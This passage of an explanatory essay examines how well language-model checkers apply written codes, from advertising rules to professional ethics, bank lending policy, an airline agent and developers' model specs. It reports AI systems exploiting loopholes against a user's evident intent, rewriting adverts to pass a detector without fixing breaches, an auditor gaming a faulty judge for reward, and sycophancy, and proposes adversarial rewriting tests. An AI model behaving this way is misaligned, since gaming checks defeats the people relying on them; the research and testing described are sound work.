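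On a test set of about 1,000 advertisements, Chen and colleagues report that 85.5% of the system's rewrites complied, and that 81.0% complied and kept the original meaning in fluent language. Gemini 3 Flash, given only instructions, reached 77.1% and 74.4%. In a three-day trial on a live platform, advertisers adopted the system's rewrites 21% more often than those from a version without reinforcement learning.

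Chen and colleagues don't report having people check whether the rewritten advertisements complied, so we can't tell how many rewrites removed the breach and how many merely used wording that the detector accepted. The adoption rate doesn't help, because an advertiser might be happy with either kind of rewrite. The researchers acknowledge optimising their system against one moderation system and a fixed set of rules, but their concern is that it may adapt poorly when these change.

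Whether new wording fixes a breach depends on what the rule forbids. One of the platform's policies forbids superlatives, such as calling an app number one in the market. A rewrite that says only that the app is popular removes the forbidden claim. Another policy forbids exaggeration, such as promising that a cream will make people look 20 years younger instantly. The promise itself breaks this policy, but the scoring guide gives full marks for meaning when a rewrite preserves the "core marketing message". A rewrite that made the same promise in vaguer words could earn nearly the maximum reward if the detector passed it.

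The system has some protection against this. Its standard instructions require rewrites to remove any suspicion of a violation, and the method for creating training data includes a search for cases where merely substituting a synonym failed. But during reinforcement learning, the detector still determines whether such a rewrite counts as compliant.

The alcohol rules forbid claims such as "helps you lose weight". An advertiser who replaces that phrase with "90 calories per can" has removed the claim, but one who replaces it with "Gentle on the Waistline" has only reworded it. If a checker passes both, it gives the advertiser no reason to choose the honest correction.

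Helping an advertiser comply therefore means removing the breach, as judged by someone who doesn't rely on the checker. If a rewriting system does this, experts should approve more of the advertisements as the checker approves more. If only the checker's pass rate rises, the system is exploiting the checker's mistakes. This can happen without bad intent, because an honest advertiser may keep revising an advertisement until it passes the checker.

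Repeated attempts make it more likely that an advertisement that breaks the rules will pass the checker. Suppose a checker misses 15% of breaches, and an advertiser submits five versions that all break the rule. If the verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Similar drafts tend to get the same verdict, which would lower that figure, but an advertiser who learned from each rejection could raise it.

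Advertisers who see only "fail" may just try different words. Guidance can reduce this trial and error by telling them what has to change. The ASA's *How people interpret ads relating to prescription only weight loss medicines summary* says the regulator will use its consumer research to explain more clearly how companies can promote weight-loss services without indirectly advertising the medicines.

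### Can models recognise a loophole?

Nunes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Murthy and others in which language models could tell the difference between breaking a rule outright and exploiting a loophole. Later experiments suggest that a model can recognise the intended meaning of an instruction and still act against it.

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects, such as gold rings. When the researchers asked what the user wanted, all the larger models correctly answered more than one. Yet Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. Neither model gave more when it had 10,000 objects or when the objects were cheap.

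The researchers gave these models a goal that conflicted with the user's, which a checker wouldn't normally have. The models' behaviour is therefore a better guide to how an AI system would draft advertisements for a client than to how it would check them. The models interpreted the request correctly, which is encouraging for their use as checkers, though "some" is much easier to interpret than most advertising rules.

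Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied more difficult loopholes. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed or tried to close. They removed the fixes and trained a model to get the best outcome under the remaining rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. In the sets based on real regulations, its strategies matched 61% of the known fixes.

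When the researchers asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. It did best when a strategy raised an explicit legal or ethical issue, and worse when the loophole lay in an ambiguous procedure or in how several rules interacted. This is a good reason not to let the model that drafts an advertisement also certify it. A separate checker given the purpose of each rule might do better.

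Liu and colleagues also added a new rule whenever a strategy succeeded. In longer runs, later strategies often worked the same way as earlier ones but were worded to fit the new rules. An advertising regulator would have a similar problem if it banned the phrase "easy on the waist", because advertisers could still write "Gentle on the Waistline". A language model simulated each strategy's consequences, so the experiments show how such loopholes can arise but not how often advertisers would use them.

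### A test with rewritten advertisements

To find out how well a checker copes with adversarial drafting, a tester can have advertisements rewritten and then compare its verdicts with those of experts:

1. **Choose the originals.** Use upheld rulings in which the breach is visible in the words or pictures, and leave out cases that depend on outside evidence. Add some cleared advertisements.
2. **Write new versions.** Use several drafters, both people and models, with the same limit on attempts. Some should try to correct the breach honestly and others to keep the forbidden message. This work should stay in a closed test, with no advertisement published.
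3. **Relabel every version.** Experts should decide whether it breaks the code and whether it still conveys the original message, without seeing the checker's verdict or knowing what the drafter was trying to do.
4. **Run the checker.** Use the same instructions and threshold as in normal operation, and report disguises and loopholes separately.
5. **Keep some versions back.** After improving the checker, test it on versions that played no part in the improvement.

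Several drafting models are necessary because models differ in what they try. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that, where a written policy had gaps, GPT-5 tried workarounds most often and Kimi K2 Thinking was the most cautious. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026), a trick's use depends both on how readily the checker accepts it and on how often the drafting model happens to try it.

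In this invented example, the checker flags 85 of 100 advertisements that had complaints upheld against them, a recall of 85%. Drafters then rewrite all 100, and experts still see a breach in 60 of the new versions.

| | Originals | Rewrites still in breach | Rewrites now compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Checker flags | 85 | 30 | 4 |
| Checker clears | 15 | 30 | 36 |

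The checker flags 30 of the 60 remaining breaches, so its recall falls from 85% to 50%. With only 60 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 62%, but the fall is too large for chance to explain.

Without the experts' new labels, the tester could misread the results in two ways. Treating all 100 rewrites as breaches would give a recall of 34%, because the checker flags 34 of them, but it would count 36 correct clearances as misses. If the tester instead assumed that every rewrite that passed was compliant, they would conclude that rewriting had fixed 66 advertisements, when 30 of those still break the code.

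The tester should also look at the original versions of the 60 advertisements that remain in breach. If the checker had flagged 54 of those originals, the fairest comparison would be 90% against 50%, because both figures would cover the same advertisements.

The checker's recall could differ greatly between disguises and loopholes even though it is 50% overall. For example, if each accounts for 30 of the remaining breaches, and the checker flags 22 of the disguises and eight of the loopholes, its recall is 73% on disguises but only 27% on loopholes. Teaching it more slang would then do little to fix its main weakness, which is missing loopholes.

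If experts aren't sure why the checker missed a breach, the tester can add a neutral explanation of what the advertisement conveys, such as "a skinny jab is a weight-loss injection", and run the checker again. The explanation mustn't say that the advertisement breaks the code. If the checker now finds the breach, it probably hadn't understood the advertisement. If it still misses the breach, it more likely misinterpreted the rule.

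### Which defences have researchers tested?

One defence is to have the checker judge an advertisement's overall impression on consumers, as the ASA does. Its instructions could include findings from the ASA's research, such as that people associate injector pens and body mass index requirements with weight-loss injections. The checker would first state what consumers would understand from the advertisement, then apply the rule to that meaning.

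In the closest test, Xu and colleagues had one model describe an image and another judge the description. GPT-4o scored 29.1% for exact matches when it did both jobs at once. The score was 32.8% when GPT-4o described the images and GPT-4.1 judged the descriptions. The gain is small, and some of it may come from using a second model. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the method withstands repeated rewriting.

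One way to try to close loopholes is to state each rule's purpose. The models that Nunes and colleagues tested took account of a rule's purpose when the case explained it, but nobody in those cases was trying to get past the model. Stating the purpose could also cause over-flagging. Companies are allowed to promote weight-loss services responsibly, but a checker told only to prevent the promotion of weight-loss medicines might flag every advertisement for such a service. The test should therefore include lawful advertisements for these services.

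Random human audits don't rely on the checker's judgment, so they can reveal tricks that nobody anticipated, but finding rare tricks takes a large sample. If 1% of the advertisements that pass are evasive, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are evasive, the chance is only about 26%. An operator can improve the odds by also auditing advertisements that passed after earlier versions failed. The ASA checked unflagged advertisements in its alcohol trial, but neither that trial nor the rewriting studies measured how well audits catch advertisers who are trying to evade a checker.

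Researchers have tested extra training and examples more directly. On EVADE-Bench, models scored higher when they were shown a similar labelled text or fine-tuned on labelled images, but both tests used a fixed set of advertisements. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 labelled posts and then tested them against repeated rewriting. The miss rate fell by about three percentage points for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

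Changing the checker, or keeping its identity secret, may offer some protection. In tests with three leading models, rewrites developed to pass one model also passed another about half the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time for the original target. Limiting the number of attempts might also help, but the limit would have to be low, because Jian and colleagues found that success rose fastest in the early rounds.

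A regulator can also act against the advertisers. The ASA reports that, after targeted action on weight-loss medicines, about 99% of the paid advertisements it monitored complied with its enforcement notice. It found a higher risk in influencer and affiliate advertising, and it is investigating newer "grey area" approaches such as promotional pricing. If these approaches were rare at the time of the original 900 or so breaches, a checker trained only on those breaches would have had few examples of them to learn from.

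## Whether the results carry over to other written codes

Advertising is unusually convenient for testing a model checker because most advertisements are short and the ASA publishes reasoned rulings on them. The CAP Code also gives the ASA Council the final say, so a tester knows whose verdict the checker has to predict. Other codes lack one or more of these advantages.

| Code | Are the cases short? | Are there public, reasoned rulings? | Does one body have the final say? |
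|---|---|---|---|
| UK advertising code | Mostly | Yes | Yes, the ASA Council |
| Professional codes of ethics | Sometimes | Depends on the profession | Depends on the profession |
| A bank's lending policy | No | No, the bank's records are private | Yes, the bank |
| Rules for an AI agent | No, a breach may depend on a series of actions | No | Usually the company that runs the agent |
| AI developers' codes for their models | Sometimes | No | The developer, which is judging its own product |

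Testing methods carry over to other written codes more easily than scores do. A tester can swap a clause or hide the model's verdict from reviewers under any code, but a model's 40% precision on alcohol advertisements is almost no help in predicting its precision on loans.

### Fifteen Russian codes of professional ethics

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants would help professionals break their own codes. For example, a user might ask for a client statement that combines items the code requires to be listed separately. The request looks like routine editing, so an ordinary safety filter would not flag it.

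The researchers took 15 Russian-language codes, for professions ranging from notaries to nurses, and had a language model turn each suitable clause into workplace scenarios. For each scenario, the model wrote at least one request that conflicted with the clause, along with a harmless one set in the same situation. This produced 3,433 pairs. Most clauses were unsuitable. A researcher read a sample of 745 by hand and found that a piece of text could break only 155 of them, about one in five. About a third contained no rule at all.

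A model judge then read the clause, the scenario, the request and the assistant's answer. It recorded separately whether the answer did what the user asked, whether its content conflicted with the clause, and whether it refused or gave a warning. A fixed formula combined the three, so a breach still counted as a breach even if the answer included a warning.

The human baseline was a set of ratings by specialists in the relevant fields, rather than disciplinary rulings. Three specialists rated 1,860 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and an adjudicator settled the cases they left unresolved. The researchers chose the judge's model and instructions before collecting any of these labels and didn't change them afterwards. The table shows the judge's agreement with the adjudicated labels on the 1,200 answers to conflicting requests.

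| Question | Gwet's AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the answer do what the user asked? | 0.894 | 0.726 |
| Did its content conflict with the clause? | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Did it refuse or warn? | 0.926 | 0.880 |

AC1 corrects for chance differently from kappa, and the difference can be large when breaches are rare. For yes-or-no verdicts, if *p* is the average of the two deciders' breach rates, AC1 uses:

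chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

In the illustrative alcohol example with 6,000 advertisements, the checker's kappa was 0.47, but its AC1 would be 0.94. A checker that cleared every advertisement would score 0.96, so readers who see a high AC1 should check the kappa too. In TenetBench, both measures are high for judgments of whether an answer broke the clause, so that result doesn't depend on which one is used.

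Pairs of specialists agreed less on this question (AC1 between 0.731 and 0.840) than the judge did with the adjudicated labels. That doesn't make the judge better than a specialist, because adjudicated labels are easier to match. The judge showed no sign of over-flagging on the harmless requests. It found a breach in 12.3% of the answers the specialists labelled, and the specialists found one in 13.6%.

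The judge's instructions described how the scenario had been built to threaten the clause, which a checker in ordinary use wouldn't have. The specialists saw the same description. When Anichkov and colleagues removed the description, a net 6% of verdicts moved towards "no violation", and agreement with the specialists on breaches fell from 0.915 to 0.872.

They also tested whether the judge was applying the clause at all, which the Dutch influencer study couldn't establish. They took 300 answers that the judge had found in breach and replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge changed 91% of its verdicts to "no violation". When the replacement came from the same code, it changed 69%, but some of those clauses did apply to the answer. This is good evidence that the judge responds to the text it receives. They didn't test the reverse, replacing a clause that doesn't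 apply with one that does.

The results suggest that a model can apply a single clause to a short text much as specialists would. They don't show that it can predict a disciplinary committee's decision, which may depend on what the professional later did with the text. Five of the 15 codes are only advisory.

### A bank's lending policy

Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a checker for corporate loans at Erste Bank in Austria. The bank's policy runs to 50 pages and 90 numbered paragraphs, many of which concern internal procedures rather than the content of an application. The model, Claude Opus 4.8, first had to find the paragraphs that a loan application could satisfy or break. It extracted 37 different rules over five attempts, and 33 of them appeared every time. Voboril kept the 36 that appeared in at least three attempts.

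The model then checked each rule separately against 11 real applications, making 396 checks:

| Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 |
| Policy exception | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Needs manual review | 2 |

A policy exception is a departure from the rules that the bank may allow but must document. The checker marked 11 of the 13 exceptions the bank already knew of in these applications. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 96%.

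Both misses involved more than a failure to understand the rule. In one, the model recognised the exception but marked the application compliant because the application already disclosed it. In the other, the application lacked covenants (conditions a borrower must keep to, such as a maximum level of debt). The document ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't tell which loan they belonged to. Advertisements seldom create this kind of problem, so a good score on them wouldn't show that a model can handle it.

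The checker also found exceptions that the bank's staff had overlooked, including missing collateral. The 13 known exceptions were therefore an incomplete baseline, and some flags that looked like false alarms may have been correct. Voboril reports that the checker tended to over-flag, but an expert reviewed only selected findings, so the share of flags that were correct is unknown. All 11 applications contained known exceptions, so the study also doesn't show how many false alarms the checker would raise on an application with no exceptions.

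The bank could fill these gaps more easily than an outside researcher, because it has the final say on its own policy. Its credit specialists could review every flag on a random sample of applications, along with some of the checks the model marked compliant.

### An airline assistant's rules

AI agents are a harder case because whether an action breaks a rule can depend on what happened several steps earlier. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant for a simulated flight-booking service with 20 rules. They trained a second model, the auditor, to pose as a customer and lead the assistant into breaking the rules.

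Program code checked 16 of the rules. During training, a model judge helped score the other four: mention premium options, suggest a return flight when one seems likely, get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and never reveal internal price codes.

Two of the researchers then independently labelled 208 instances of these four rules. They disagreed on one, for a kappa of 0.985. The judge's verdicts on the other 207 were very different:

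| | People see a violation | People see no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge sees no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge found violations in 77% of instances, while the people found them in 20%. Its precision was 24% and its recall 90%, compared with 40% and 65% in the ASA's alcohol trial. It agreed with the people on 39.6% of instances, whereas a judge that never found a violation would have agreed on 80%. Its kappa was 0.084, barely better than chance.

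The people who set this baseline also wrote the study, so outsiders might have agreed less often, though they would have had to disagree a great deal for the judge to compare well. A more serious limit is that the sample came from conversations with auditors. If some auditors had learned to exploit the judge, it may have looked worse than it would on ordinary conversations.

Before the human check, the researchers had rerun the judge on 50 conversations, and over 90% of the labels stayed the same. The judge was consistently wrong, which rerunning it could not reveal. The tests of reworded safety policies also repeated questions, so they can detect a checker whose answers change but not one that makes the same mistake each time.

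The judge's precision on the confirmation rule was zero. The assistant almost never changed a booking, so it could rarely have broken this rule. The judge may have flagged violations because the customer hadn't confirmed anything, without checking whether the assistant had done anything that required confirmation. A checker would make a similar mistake if it flagged an orange juice advertisement for not stating the drink's alcoholic strength.

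### When the judge's verdict becomes a reward

The judge's mistakes also affected training, because the auditor earned a reward whenever the judge decided that the assistant had broken a rule. The reward was larger for more serious rules. The first breach of the confirmation rule in a conversation had a weight of 4, compared with 0.5 for failing to mention premium options. The judge was least accurate on the confirmation rule, which had the highest weight of the four rules.

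Mishra, Sharma and colleagues found that the number of confirmation breaches the judge reported rose from 133 to 302 as training continued under GRPO, a method that strengthens whichever of several attempts scored highest. A program that checked whether the assistant had changed a booking without confirmation found no such changes. The auditor had become better at producing conversations that the judge wrongly reported as breaches. The researchers saw no similar rise under DPO, a method that uses only which attempts were best and worst.

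The study's main result changed little when the researchers rescored every method with program code alone. The share of rules that the best auditors got the assistant to break fell from 60% to 55%, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The researchers could correct the scores because they had an independent check, which a regulator or developer often wouldn't have for a rule that calls for judgement.

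PROBE trained only the auditor, not the assistant. The same judge would also be poorly suited to training the assistant, because it flagged 121 of the 165 acceptable instances (73%) as well as 38 of the 42 real violations (90%). If those rates held, an assistant that went from always breaking the rules to never breaking them would be flagged only 17 percentage points less often. Training would then favour any trick that lowered the rate by more, such as a phrase that happened to make the judge less likely to flag a response.

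When a checker is used as a reward, the errors that matter most depend on what is being rewarded. An auditor looking for breaches benefits from false alarms, while a system that rewrites advertisements until they pass, like the one at Tencent, benefits from missed breaches. A developer should measure both kinds of error before using the checker this way, then keep comparing its verdicts with human ones during training, since the mix of cases changes as the model learns.

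### Codes that AI developers write for their own models

AI developers also write codes of conduct, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes two broad ways to guide a model, giving it clear rules or cultivating its judgement. This is close to the distinction lawyers draw between rules and standards.

To check compliance, a tester usually sends the model a request that puts pressure on one of the code's principles. Another language model, the grader, receives the request, the answer and some or all of the code, then decides whether the answer complies. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own set of tests for the Model Spec.

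In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three graders the complete Model Spec and 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42 (Fleiss' kappa).

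In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The o3 grader judged this compliant because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the code rather than oversights. The requests were designed to set values against each other, so graders would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations.

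Graders have agreed more closely on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests models against it, using three leading models as graders, and kappa between pairs of graders was 0.66 to 0.70. Adding examples to the instructions raised kappa between ChatGPT and Gemini from 0.69 to 0.77. The graders' verdicts also matched human labels well, though each model did slightly worse when judging its own answers.

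A grader can also follow the narrow wording of a code and miss its purpose, as Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) say happened in *SpecEval*. They tested models against a passage in the Model Spec about preventing imminent harm. The passage tells the assistant to give a disclaimer and only generic advice, because improper advice could injure someone. The graders marked answers as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life.

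The graders' instructions may partly explain the verdict, because they contained only the passage in question and some examples. This is like testing an advertising checker without giving it rule 1.2. The passage is also badly worded for an emergency, so a different grader might reach the same verdict unless OpenAI rewrote it.

*SpecEval* mainly measured how often developers' models satisfied the developers' own codes, as graded by a model from the same developer. Anthropic's models scored 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Averaging the results from three developers' graders would have given similar scores, which is some evidence against favouritism. It doesn't show that the graders were right, since all three could share a mistake like the one about CPR.

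Newer models appear to comply more often. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports that violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Violations of the Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The downward trend is probably reliable because the same procedure measured each generation, but the exact rates are less certain. The procedure rechecks only the conversations it has flagged, which can remove false alarms but can't find missed violations.

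### Is a grader like a judge?

Caputo's comparison of models with judges also covers developers' codes. In his simplified account, a judge starts with the enacted rules and how earlier cases applied them. If several readings still fit, she chooses between them by appealing to values such as justice, and her reasons guide later judges. A language model also extends patterns from past examples to a new situation, and its developers add principles to steer it when several answers are plausible.

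In a training method called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Caputo compares this with Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should read the law according to the principles that best justify it. He compares training methods that rely on past cases with Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning by analogy, in which people can agree on a result without agreeing on a general theory.

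The comparison fits the homeschool case well. The Model Spec requires accuracy, but the graders had to decide whether an omission could be inaccurate, and either reading was defensible. The comparison fits less well after the decision, because a grader lacks the ASA Council's authority. A grader's verdict doesn't bind other graders, or even the same grader the next day, and it usually can't be appealed. A pattern may be common in a model's training data even though nobody had the authority to decide it.

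*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on this gap. In one of its examples, GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting humans come to harm. It locked a couple in the lift to protect them from a deadly virus outside, but later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good. GPT-4 had interpreted the same laws in two different ways, and nobody had reviewed either interpretation.

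He and colleagues propose two remedies borrowed from law: revising ambiguous rules until a panel of models disagrees about them less, and telling the models which method of interpretation to use, as legal conventions do for judges. Both made the panel's verdicts more consistent on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. Consistency is useful, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as they would be if every model on the panel condemned the CPR instructions.

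### What could replace published rulings?

Disagreement among models can at least show where a code is unclear. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which models from different companies judge the same conversations. When their judgments differ, an AI system traces the difference to a section of the code and drafts a correction for a person to review. This improves the code, but it can't provide the human baseline, because a mistake that all the models share produces no disagreement.

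Ordinary people are another possible source of verdicts. For *Reflect* (2026), researchers recruited 50 participants online and found a model's judgements "reasonably consistent" with theirs. They also compared the participants with one another, which is necessary to know how much agreement to expect. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), human reviewers had a searchable copy of the code and couldn't see the official answers, but each item had only one reviewer, so there was no way to tell whether a second would have agreed. One model also answered 94.2% of a sample of those items correctly without seeing the code, and 98.3% with it, so the items are a weak test of whether a model is applying the text.

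A small set of carefully decided cases may be more useful than a large set of quick labels. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) examines how models behave when users push them to give in. Six models labelled this behaviour more consistently than three people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66 against 0.46). Parikh then settled the disputed labels, and the models' majority matched the resulting set at 0.83. He acknowledges that this is partly circular, because at least three models had already proposed nearly all the labels he added. He concludes that people should write the definitions and be responsible for a small reference set, while models do the labelling in bulk. His definitions covered behaviour that a non-specialist can judge, so the conclusion may not extend to medical or legal advice.

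The developer could also publish its own rulings. It has the best claim to know what its code means, and its decisions would be the right baseline for a grader it uses in training. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should describe how they ensure that models follow their codes and report how well the models do. But a developer has an interest in finding its own models compliant. The failures that become public also tend to be obvious, such as the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec. A test set made from such failures would have the same fault as one made only from upheld advertising complaints, because both would contain only violations.

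An independent panel would come closest to the ASA Council. Its members could apply a fixed version of the code to a random sample of conversations and to a separate set of difficult ones. They would record their verdicts separately before discussing them, then publish the decision, the reasons and the size of the majority. The developer could reply or ask for a review. Testers would need to keep some cases unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers. About 140 random cases would be enough to estimate an agreement rate near 90% to within about five percentage points, though studying rare breaches would require a larger sample.

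Such a panel's rulings would show how informed outsiders understand the published text, which users have to rely on. The panel would have no authority over what the developer meant. If the developer rejected a ruling, it could rewrite the passage, and the panel could decide the same case again under the new wording.
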